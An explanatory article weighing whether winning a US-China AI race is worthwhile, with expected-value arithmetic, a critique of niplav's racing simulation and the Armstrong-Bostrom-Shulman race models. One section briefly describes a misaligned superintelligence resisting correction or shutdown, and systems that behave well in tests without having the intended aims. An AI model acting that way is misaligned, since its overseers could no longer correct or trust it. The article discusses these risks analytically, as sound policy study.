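# Is winning an AI race worth it if both sides would build similarly dangerous systems?

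## The question and the people who ask it

The AI race is the competition between the United States and China, and among the companies inside each country, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Private companies build most of these systems. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Governments buy the products, pay for some of the research and restrict the sale of advanced chips. American politicians of both parties say their country has to win the race.

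Whether an AI race is worth winning depends largely on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, but many researchers think someone may, and many of them doubt the builder could control it. If American and Chinese developers would run roughly the same risk of losing control, a victory for either could end in the same disaster, so the case for winning needs a further argument. Some people expect the world after a Chinese victory to be so much worse that they would take a large risk to avoid it. Others expect that a side with a comfortable lead would use it to be careful. Critics of these arguments reply that most of the danger comes from rushing.

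### What counts as winning

In American policy, "winning" usually refers to markets and standards. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) compares the competition to the space race and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. The government's web page for the plan describes success abroad as worldwide adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware and standards. A country could achieve all of this with ordinary commercial products, without ever building a superintelligence.

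The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, seeks military dominance and is racing to adopt AI that companies have already built. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force and told officials to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

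Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) as a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. He feared that authoritarian rulers would use it to conquer the world and enforce total control at home. On this view, winning means having the first superintelligence, and whoever loses may not get another chance.

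The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that the AI race has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race. They point out that military technologies have historically spread to every country able to build them, and they expect AI to spread faster, so whoever pulls ahead would gain only a temporary advantage. For a lasting victory, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten annihilation credibly enough to force permanent submission. They add that politicians who want such a victory should admit it.

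Arbel and Tokson allow for one exception. An AI system good enough to improve itself might extend its lead so quickly that nobody could catch up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that each generation of AI will help to design the next, which could give the leader a runaway advantage. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns instead, with hardware and electricity as the bottlenecks. They think China may have the advantage there, because it is adding generating capacity quickly and leads in making solar panels. Their argument works well against the commercial and military meanings of victory, but it is less secure against the race to superintelligence, where it depends, like Amodei's, on a forecast about self-improvement.

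### Why the winner could lose control

Developers build a modern AI system by training a very large network on text and tasks and strengthening whatever produces the outputs they like, rather than by writing out its behaviour rule by rule. They find out afterwards what the training has produced. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

With present systems, people can often catch the problem by reading the output and fix it by retraining the model. This check weakens as systems improve, because people cannot reliably grade work they cannot follow, and a system can learn to behave well in tests without having the aims its testers hoped for. Amodei mentions a small puzzle of this kind, in which developers tell a model to obey humans and to avoid various bad acts, and the model then encounters evidence that many humans commit those acts. It is not clear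 how the model would resolve the contradiction.

A misaligned superintelligence would have reason to resist correction, since being switched off or retrained would keep it from its aims, and by definition it would be better than its makers at planning, persuasion and programming. People fear that it would cause a catastrophe, which here means human extinction or permanent loss of human control to AI, whoever built it. Nobody has observed misalignment lead to catastrophe, and researchers disagree widely about how likely that is. They have observed, however, that alignment is unfinished even on today's models. Arbel and Tokson call the results so far brittle and incomplete, and they see no sense in building systems that surpass people in every area before solving the problem at much lower levels of ability.

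People who badly want the United States to win often accept most of this. According to a forum post, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thought aligning superhuman systems would be difficult but probably doable. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues for a "Free World" victory but admits that existential risks "remain for any winner". *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog review that Philipp Dubach updated in August 2026, found Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. It also judged that research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems had weakened his confidence about safety.

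### Two reasons for wanting one side ahead

The current argument for a "lead of the democracies" comes mostly from two 2024 essays, one by Aschenbrenner in June and one by Amodei in October. A lead is how far one side's best AI systems are ahead of the other's, usually measured in months. Between them, the two men gave two separate reasons for wanting the democracies to have one.

One reason to want a side ahead is safety, because its lead is expected to lower the chance of catastrophe. Aschenbrenner wrote that every month of lead would matter for safety. He thought the greatest risk lay in a tight race, where each side throws caution aside for fear that the other will get superintelligence first, and that only a healthy lead would leave a margin for error. Elsewhere in *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that a lead of one or two years would give a reasonable margin to get safety right, but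 one or two months would not. The argument assumes that the leader will spend the extra time on safety rather than on getting further ahead.

People who hold the values reason want one side to win because they expect that side to shape a better world if catastrophe is avoided. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by itself, and thought it likely to improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wanted democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. He uses "powerful AI" for systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and run in millions of copies.

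Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to every country that supported it, until the remaining rivals decided that accepting the offer was better than competing. He called this his "current guess" at the best approach. If it went well, the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies holding a lasting advantage.

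By January 2026, Amodei was writing more about what happens if things go badly. Autocrats today depend on people to carry out their orders, and people will refuse some of them. Amodei fears that AI would remove this limit. Even if several autocratic blocs could not defeat one another, each might repress its own people with no prospect of being overthrown. The general term for this danger is lock-in, in which advanced AI helps make a political order or set of values permanent or nearly permanent.

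In *Current Affairs* style, some critics go after the premise.

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a country treats its own people, while the concern about a rival with new weapons should be whether it is aggressive. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China. The objection weakens the fear of conquest more than it weakens the argument from values, since permanent repression of more than a billion people would be terrible even if it never spread beyond China.

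The two reasons can favour different sides. If Chinese developers turned out to be slower and more careful than American ones, someone who cared only about safety should want China ahead, while someone who dreads a world on the Chinese Communist Party's terms could still want America ahead. If the most careful developers were American but their government meant to turn AI against its own citizens, the safety reason would still favour the American side, but the values reason might not. Amodei also takes this danger seriously, arguing that AI tools need so few people to operate them that a democratic government could get around the safeguards that normally restrain its army and intelligence services.

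### Preferring, leading and racing

People who want the same side to win can still disagree about what to do. A government can try to keep a lead by holding the rival back, for instance by refusing to sell it chips or by protecting laboratories against theft. Racing, by contrast, means speeding up AI development to reach superintelligence before a rival.

Amodei relies on this difference in his 2026 essay. He wants to deny China chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, giving democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully, as long as they stayed comfortably ahead. His 2024 entente strategy was less clear-cut, because scaling quickly was one of its steps.

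Arbel and Tokson think a lead in AI is worth having, but they don't think it justifies a race. They would treat AI like any other competitive industry, with normal regulation and investment in chip design, data centres and power. They also doubt that speed produces a lead. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Followers can also catch up cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

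Their counterexamples are leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-printing machines, which have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, capital and skills that are hard to copy. If that is right, a lead in chip-making should be easier to keep than a lead in models, which is a point in favour of Amodei's buffer and against simply going faster. Anyone who argues from "our side should win" to "our side should race" has to show that speed widens the gap and that the gain is worth the extra risk of an accident.

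### The main positions

People who would win first and accept the risk think falling behind is the greater danger. Hegseth wrote in a memorandum for the Department of War that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification rules among the "blockers" to be removed when they hinder rapid fielding, and set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-mediated AI, and President Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" the technology.

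Hegseth, however, was writing about fielding AI in the armed forces, not about building superintelligence, and he never defined "alignment". Arbel and Tokson take him to mean alignment between humans and AI, which is plausible but is their interpretation. The administration has also addressed the matter since then. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a later presidential memorandum requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

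A second group, which includes Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic, wants to keep a lead in order to be careful. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, America defends its advantage in compute (the chips and processing power used to train and run AI models), which makes safety talks with China more likely. In the worse one, American policymakers fail to act, Chinese firms catch up, and authoritarian governments shape the rules. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells frontier models and competes with those Chinese firms. The physicist Max Tegmark critically describes the wider camp as people who want to "race to superintelligence safely".

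Others think it hardly matters who wins, because a superintelligence that nobody controls would not serve the country that built it. Tegmark comes close to this view in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, where he calls Amodei's strategy fundamentally flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and contrary to American national security interests. Someone can agree with him about uncontrolled AI and still care who wins, if the winner has a fair chance of keeping control.

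Finally, some people think nobody should build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, oppose building it with methods like today's because they think it would kill everyone, as they argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Arbel and Tokson say that building it before anyone understands how to make it reliably safe would be "collective suicide with extra steps". Amodei replies that stopping is not a real option. He argues that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop.

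## When a more dangerous winner could still be preferable

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, summarised an objection by the blogger Scott Alexander to slowing AI down. He feared that safety campaigners would mostly slow the United States, so people elsewhere would build advanced AI first. The world's survival would then depend on those people's competence, and its future after that on their values.

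When the side with better values is less competent, and therefore more dangerous, a person has to decide how much extra danger to accept for a better world afterwards. Simple arithmetic shows when it is reasonable to hope that the more dangerous side wins, and why that hope alone is a poor reason to race.

### Comparing two victories

In a controlled victory, the winner builds superintelligence and people stay in charge of it. On a scale where catastrophe is worth 0 and a controlled victory for one's own side is worth 1, a controlled victory for the rival is worth v. The shortfall, 1 − v, is known as "enmity" in race models.

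A person can find their own v by comparing a controlled victory for the rival with a gamble that ends in either a controlled victory for their own side or catastrophe. If they would be equally content with either option when the gamble gives their side an 80% chance of victory and a 20% chance of catastrophe, their v is 0.8. Someone who would take the gamble over the rival's victory even if the chance of catastrophe were 80% has a v of 0.2 or less.

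Call the chance that one's own side causes a catastrophe, if it wins, p_A, and the rival's chance p_B. One's own side keeps control with probability 1 − p_A, and that outcome is worth 1, so its victory has an expected value of 1 − p_A. The rival keeps control with probability 1 − p_B, and that outcome is worth v. One's own side's victory is therefore better when

1 − p_A > v(1 − p_B).

Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe and v is 0.8. The rival's victory is then worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Victory for one's own side is worth more than that if its chance of keeping control is above 40%, so it is preferable at any risk of catastrophe below 60%. The table gives this break-even risk for other values.

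| Rival's risk of catastrophe | v = 0.99 | v = 0.8 | v = 0.5 | v = 0.2 | v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.9% | 28% | 55% | 82% | 100% |
| 50% | 50.5% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 92% | 95% | 98% | 100% |

A more dangerous winner can therefore be preferable, even a much more dangerous one if v is low. A person with a v of 0.2 should want their own side to win at an 85% risk of catastrophe even if the rival's risk is only 50%. With a v of 0.99 and the same rival risk, they should accept at most half a percentage point of extra risk from their own side. Nobody can estimate the danger that finely, so a person who thinks the two worlds would be almost equally good should hope that the safer side wins.

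If v = 0, a victory in which the rival keeps control of its AI is no better than catastrophe, and any risk of catastrophe short of certainty is worth taking to prevent it. If v is negative, that victory is worse than extinction. Politicians who describe a rival's rule as a fate worse than death are making this claim, probably without having thought through what it implies. Anyone who believes it must prefer certain catastrophe caused by their own side to a victory by a rival who might keep control. They must also hope that, if the rival wins, its AI escapes.

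If both sides run the same risk p of losing control, a victory by one's own side is better than a victory by the other by (1 − p)(1 − v). This is positive when p and v are both below 1, so there is still some reason to prefer one's own side, but it weakens as the danger grows. With v at 0.8, the gain from winning is 0.18 when p is 10% and only 0.02 when p is 90%. Two people who dislike the Chinese government equally can therefore disagree by a factor of nine about how much it matters who wins, because one of them thinks the winner will probably lose control. This may explain some of the dispute between Amodei and Tegmark.

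The same expression gives how much extra danger a person should tolerate from their own side. If the rival's risk is 10% and v is 0.8, one's own side can be up to 18 percentage points more dangerous and still be preferable. If the rival's risk is 90% and v is unchanged, the limit is only two points, because the rival's chance of keeping control is already so low that one's own side can't have a much lower one.

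Setting the value of one's own victory at 1 can hide an assumption about who would be in charge afterwards. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators inside the United States. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that an American victory ends in a dictatorship as bad as the rival's, and that v was 0.2 before accounting for this. An American victory is then worth 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.8, on the old scale. Dividing by 0.8 to set an American victory back at 1 raises v to 0.25. If the rival's risk is 50%, the highest acceptable American risk falls from 90% to 87.5%. The correction would be larger for someone who thought dictatorship at home more likely.

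### Preferring to win and choosing to race

Governments can choose to go faster, but they cannot choose who wins. Going faster may raise both their chance of winning and the danger. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* distinguishes the claim that the United States would finish ahead of China from the claim that racing would leave the United States better off than some other strategy would. Advocates of racing tend to treat these as one claim. A country can gain power over its rival through an arms race and still end up worse off than before.

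Let w be the chance that one's own side wins. To keep things simple, assume that either winner would run the same risk p. The expected value of the whole contest is

(1 − p)[w + (1 − w)v].

The part in square brackets is how good the world would be on average if people kept control, allowing for either side winning. Racing raises w. If it also raises p, racing is worth it only if the better odds of winning make up for the lower chance of anyone keeping control.

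Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning without a race, and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. If v is 0.5, the bracket is 0.75 and the expected value is 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.525. Now suppose racing would raise one side's chance of winning to 80%. The bracket becomes 0.9, so racing is worthwhile for that side only if (1 − p) × 0.9 is more than 0.525, which requires p to be below about 41.7%. If v is 0.9, the same improvement in the odds is worth much less, and racing is worthwhile only if p is below about 32.1%.

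Even a person with a v of 0, who would prefer their own side's victory at any risk of losing control short of certainty, should not race if racing raises that risk above 56.25%. Without a race, they have a 35% chance of the outcome they want (a 50% chance of winning and then a 70% chance of keeping control). If racing raises their chance of winning to 80%, any risk above 56.25% leaves them with less than a 35% chance of both winning and keeping control.

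These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much a crash programme would improve America's odds or how much danger it would add. With v at 0.5 and the odds rising from 50% to 80%, racing can reduce the chance of keeping control by up to a sixth before it does net harm, whatever the starting risk. That sixth is nearly twelve percentage points if the risk starts at 30%, but less than two if it starts at 90%.

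Assuming that the American chance of winning rises from 50% to 80% also favors the case for racing, because it supposes that the rival does not respond. If China speeds up too and the American chance rises only to 55%, the highest acceptable risk with v at 0.5 is about 32.3%. If both sides speed up equally and the odds don't change, racing can be worthwhile only if it lowers the risk.

A side that races to a long lead might use it to work on safety, as Aschenbrenner hopes. Racing would then both raise w and lower p in the formula, making it an easy choice. Whether racing is worth it depends on facts that the formula can't provide. Grace lists some of them in an essay for TIME, including how much safety a slower pace adds and how much one party's safety work reduces the danger.

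A government can judge v entirely by its own interests and still find that racing makes its prospects worse. Grace (2026) similarly argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good, "even selfishly".

In the scenarios so far, someone always builds superintelligence. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, gives an example that includes the option of going slower. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own side rushes and wins, and 60% if the competitor wins. If neither side rushes, the chance is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between the ones the two sides prefer.

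If the competitor is certain to rush, Carlsmith sees a strong argument for rushing too, since being first means both a lower risk and a better world. He adds that a side that thinks it is the less safe one would have to weigh the extra risk against its preference for its own order, which is the comparison in the table above. But if the competitor would hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. If the world in which neither side rushes is valued halfway between the two orders, holding back is better for anyone whose v is above about 0.11. Below that, rushing is only slightly better, at most 0.5 against 0.45 when v = 0.

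*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, compares being the only builder of superintelligence with nobody building it. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, building alone is worthwhile only while the risk of catastrophe is below 10%. If the two are equally large, the limit is 50%. How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this threshold, because a rival that isn't building can't win. Fear of a Chinese victory is therefore relevant only to the extent that China would build superintelligence.

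The ratio of nine to one is an assumption, and a commenter on the post thought it might be far too high, because the winner of a race to superintelligence could gain the resources of much of the universe. The benefit of winning might then equal or exceed the harm of a catastrophe. The commenter doubted that this would matter in practice, since real decision-makers do not make such calculations, but added that a leader who hoped superintelligence would end ageing might have a personal reason to hurry. The author replied that most government leaders are not considering life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

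### The argument that it only matters who wins if we survive

A popular argument for racing seems not to depend on any of these numbers. Its proponents say that who builds AI will make no difference if it kills everyone but an enormous difference if it doesn't, so one should try to build it first. Some make this argument even when they assume, for the sake of argument, that the chance of catastrophe is 95%. They say that who builds it still matters in the remaining 5%.

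A driver who is late for a flight could use the same argument to justify driving as fast as possible, because lateness won't matter if the car crashes, and arriving earlier is better if it doesn't. This argument is obviously wrong because it compares driving fast and slow within each outcome but ignores that driving fast makes a crash more likely.

The argument about AI fails in the same way if building first changes the chance of catastrophe, and is sound if it does not. With p fixed, each percentage point added to w is worth (1 − p)(1 − v)/100, which is positive whenever v is below 1 and survival is possible. So if racing does not reduce safety, a person who prefers their own side should race.

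The argument is weakest at the high levels of danger where people like to use it. Suppose the risk is 95%, v is 0.5 and racing raises one's chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If the risk stays at 95%, racing adds 0.0075 to the expected value. If the risk rises to 96%, racing does net harm, since the break-even point is about 95.8%. Such a small increase matters because the chance of keeping control is only 5% to begin with, so losing one percentage point removes a fifth of it.

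Someone could reply that building first adds no risk, because the rival will build anyway. This is a better argument, and if the rival's plans are fixed, it leads back to the comparison between two winners. But it also assumes that the second project adds no danger of its own. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* explicitly assumes that whichever superintelligence comes first will stop or defeat any later one, so only the first has to be safe.

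This convenient assumption may be false. Carlsmith notes that one side's rush could add to the extinction risk from the other's, because one alignment effort might fail when the other doesn't. If two projects each have an independent 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and neither can prevent the other's, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 51%. Joining the race would then be a poor way to protect oneself from a reckless rival.

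The argument for racing could also hold if alignment turns out to be either easy or hopeless, with little in between where care and time could affect the result. In either case, hurried developers would do about as well as slow ones, so racing would change little besides who wins. Anyone who relies on this assumption should say so, since it is a claim about the technical problem and the conclusion depends on it.

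### A simulation of racing and not racing

In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, niplav (2024), a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, tried to settle whether to race with a Monte Carlo analysis. This method gives each uncertain quantity a range of possible values, draws one at random from each range, calculates the result and repeats the process many times. niplav was tired of vague arguments between people who wanted to pause and people who feared China. Racing came out ahead in the analysis, though niplav had expected the opposite.

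The analysis covers transformative AI, a broader term than superintelligence for AI that would change the world drastically. Extinction is worth 0, and a world in which a single international consortium builds the technology without time pressure is worth 1. The other values are niplav's guesses. The last column shows each scenario's value multiplied by its chance of avoiding catastrophe.

| Scenario | Average risk of catastrophe | Average value if there is no catastrophe | Expected value |
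|---|---|---|---|
| America wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China builds it while America stands aside | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| An international consortium builds it | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On a scale where an American victory is 1, niplav valued a Chinese victory in a race at about 0.84, much higher than most advocates of racing would. One reason niplav gave for not rating it lower was a 35% probability that the people who control the technology in America would ignore the public and seize power.

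The values follow normal distributions, or bell curves. niplav made the curve for a Chinese victory in a race twice as wide as the curve for an American victory, so it gives more probability both to futures worse than extinction and to futures far better than the consortium's. The risks follow beta distributions, which keep a probability between 0 and 1. The Chinese risk figures are also more spread out, because niplav knew less about Chinese engineers and officials.

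niplav modelled when the technology would arrive in America by combining two bell curves, one centred on 2035 with a 70% weight and a much wider one centred on 2060 with a 30% weight. The median is about 2037, which matches an estimate by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. China's dates are one year later in a race. If America stands aside, China takes about four years longer, and a consortium would take about 20 years longer than America in a race.

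Racing had an average value of 0.754, compared with 0.722 for standing aside. niplav then considered a case in which America instead tries to persuade China to join the consortium, and China builds the technology alone if persuasion fails. This was worth 0.748 with a 10% chance of success, slightly less than racing, and 0.774 with a 20% chance, slightly more. niplav therefore concludes that advocating an international project is better if it has at least a 20% chance of working.

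That threshold is too high. niplav tried only 10% and 20%, and the two results imply that the lines cross at about 12.5%. The difference matters for the post's argument, which is written as a conversation. The character who favours racing says that a 10% chance of success does not sound crazy but that 20% is too high to believe, so he might have to consider 12.5% more carefully.

The simulation is also simpler than it looks. niplav drew the risks and values independently, so the average result depends only on their averages, and the shapes of their curves affect only the spread. One of the characters objects that the values should follow a different, lopsided curve, but that would not change the average result if the new curve had the same average. The dates affect this result only by deciding who wins, and with the dates niplav chose, America wins about 53% of races. The published answer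 of about 0.75 is therefore 53% of 0.86 plus 47% of 0.64.

This makes it easy to see which inputs matter. Each row below changes one assumption and repeats the multiplication.

| Change to the inputs | Racing | Standing aside |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| China's risk is 10% if America stands aside | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| America's risk in a race is 20% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| China's risk is 10% in a race and 5% if America stands aside | 0.79 | 0.81 |
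| A Chinese victory is worth half as much, with or without a race | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| America wins 84% of races | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| The risk is 60% in a race, whoever wins, and 45% without one | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The original result favours racing, and the case is strong for someone who values a Chinese victory much less than niplav does. That person would want advocacy to have about a 39% chance of success before switching to it. But modest changes in the risk estimates, which were niplav's guesses, reverse the original result.

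The fourth row matters most if the two sides would build similarly dangerous systems. niplav assumed that China would be twice as likely as America to cause a catastrophe in a race. If both had a 10% risk, and standing aside still cut China's risk by five percentage points, standing aside would be slightly better. If it cut China's risk by only a quarter, as the original figures imply, the two choices would be almost equal, at about 0.79 each. On these values, racing is better mostly because China is assumed to be more dangerous.

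The last row uses niplav's own estimates. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* gives its author's personal probability of catastrophe as about 55% in a footnote. In a later discussion, niplav explained that the post used lower figures to suit a typical reader, and gave a personal estimate of about 60%, mostly from scenarios with a race, and about 45% without one. With these figures and the post's original values, racing is clearly worse than not racing.

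### What the critics said

Some commenters disputed the premise that China is certain to win if America does not race. America might still finish first at a slower pace, or China might slow down too once the pressure eased. niplav agreed that such cases exist but did not know how to model them. The commenter who raised this had drafted a similar, still rough model and found that racing was bad unless the inputs were very strained. That two amateur models gave opposite results suggests that the answer depends a lot on who chooses the inputs.

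Another reader accused niplav of assuming the conclusion. The post says that success at alignment may depend mainly on how hard the problem is and only a little on human effort, whereas the usual complaint about races is that they reward whoever makes the least effort. niplav replied that the figures do vary with effort, since standing aside cuts China's risk by five points and a consortium would bring the risk down to 2%. The reply is fair, but the five points are still a guess, and the second row of the table shows that a ten-point cut would have changed the answer.

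A supporter of an international project also objected to the comparison between racing and advocacy, seeing no conflict between the two. A country can keep competing while it offers a treaty, they argued, and stop when the other side signs. Stopping first might even tempt the rival to catch up. If this is right, the 20% threshold applies to a choice that few advocates of a treaty are considering. Other commenters said that most people who want a pause would likewise lift it if China refused to cooperate. niplav accepted much of this and said the analysis was aimed at people who favour stopping alone.

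Someone else wanted the model to include a country that is well ahead and uses its lead to reduce the risk. niplav thought that shorter timelines and a wider gap could then reverse the answer. The published model could not show this, because America can only race, stand aside or press for a consortium. A wider gap would just make America win more often, which favours racing. The model would need a fourth choice, in which America slows down alone while ahead, spends the time on safety and still has a good chance of finishing first.

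niplav also regretted the omission of game theory. If both governments would prefer a slower pace, each one's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and a calculation that treats China's behaviour as given misses this.

The broadest criticism was that so many arbitrary inputs produce false precision, and that people might as well rank the outcomes they prefer. As niplav answered, a ranking is not enough, because choosing between risky actions also requires probabilities. The explicit numbers were also useful here because they let readers find the few assumptions that decide the answer, but they are much less useful as evidence that racing is good. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* similarly said of the wider debate that carefully chosen parameters can yield a "sloppy" argument for racing when coordination is impossible, but that the people who use it ought to regret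 the race and look for a way out.

Some of the inputs have become outdated since 2024. A median arrival date of 2037 now looks late compared with Anthropic's scenarios for 2028. Making every date earlier by the same amount would not change the result, but if the technology is only a few years away, the range of plausible dates must also be narrower, which makes a one-year lead worth more. One commenter suggested placing China a year behind America, give or take a year, instead of drawing the two dates separately. America would then win about 84% of races, and racing would be worth about 0.82. niplav later linked the dates and reported no perceptible change, so that link was probably much looser than the one the commenter suggested.

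The one-year gap was a rough guess that didn't account for a possible chip shortage. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American compute at ten times China's. If that advantage lasts, America could win more often than niplav assumed, but it might also be able to slow down without losing.

niplav's reason for doubling China's risk was that alignment had attracted less discussion there. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Xi Jinping has since mentioned the loss of control over AI in a speech, although its author was unsure what to make of it. A speech is weak evidence about what Chinese developers do. Still, if it reflects a real change, the doubled risk is the first number to revise, and racing has only a narrow advantage to lose.

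## Game models of a race that can end in disaster for everyone

The simulation by niplav does not include game theory. A game theory model starts with a list of each player's choices and how much each player values every possible result. Game theorists then look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player would want to change only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, so a race can end in a catastrophe that neither side wanted.

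### Why hostility uses up a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability equal to its s and otherwise causes a disaster.

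As before, success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets v = 1 − e, where e is enmity.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake when

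s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning. If its lead is Δ and the enmity between teams is e, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster | Value to the leader | Value to the laggard |
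|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.7 |

A lead here is measured in precautions rather than months, so a leader ahead by 0.3 can set its level of precaution 0.3 above its rival's and still tie.

When e is 1, the laggard gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would accept any chance of winning. The leader has to stay ahead of a rival willing to abandon every precaution, so its safety can be no greater than its lead. When e is 0.5, the laggard would lose something it values in a disaster, so it stops giving up precautions sooner and the leader can be twice as safe with the same lead.

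More hostile rivals care more about who succeeds, but success is also less likely, and in this model the two effects cancel out. The last two columns of the table differ by exactly 0.3 at every level of enmity shown, which means the leader's victory is worth 0.3 more to the leader than to the laggard. Both sides are much worse off when enmity is high.

The e in Δ/e is the laggard's enmity. If America is ahead, its safety depends on how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be, not on what Americans think of China. A country that wants to use its lead for safety therefore has a selfish reason to make its victory tolerable to its rival. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI might help if China believed it, but the military superiority he also wants could easily do the opposite.

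When the teams are exactly level (Δ = 0), the leader's safety in the model is 0 and disaster is certain, even if the teams hardly mind losing to each other. The result is this extreme because the highest score always wins in the model, with less room for luck than in real research, so a tiny cut in safety is enough to turn a tie into a certain victory.

### What the sides know about each other

Teams may not know how capable their rivals are, or even how capable they are themselves. Armstrong and colleagues solved their model for three cases: teams know nothing about anyone's capability, know only their own, or know everyone's. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ makes capability matter more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these average risks of disaster for two teams when µ is 1.

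| Enmity (e) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 49% | 27% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they can't tell whether skimping on safety would change the result. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk when it is weak, so the most dangerous races are those in which even the winner is weak. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, close races are the most dangerous.

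Depending on enmity (e) and µ, the risk can be higher or lower when teams know everyone's capabilities than when they know only their own. If µ is 2 and e is 1, it is 42% when they know everyone's and 33% when they know only their own. More competitors usually raise the risk too. When teams know everyone's capabilities, with e at 0.5 and µ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42% to 67%.

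Armstrong and colleagues defended the case in which teams don't know their own capability by arguing that AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That was easier to believe in 2013 than it is now, when developers publish their models' test scores and can see roughly who is ahead. But they still don't know how far any of them is from superintelligence.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. A parameter, m, sets how decisive a lead is. If one side's score is 0.3 higher than the other's, its chance of winning is about 57% when m is 1 and 86% when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the side with the higher score is certain to win, and the safety levels converge to those in the older model, including Δ/e for the leader.

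More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then improves a side's odds of winning by more. Learning about a rival's progress can raise or lower the danger. The two sides may relax if they discover that they are far apart, or start cutting back on safety if they discover that they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the race is more dangerous when each side knows the other's capability than when it knows only its own if m is above 6, and safer if m is below 6.

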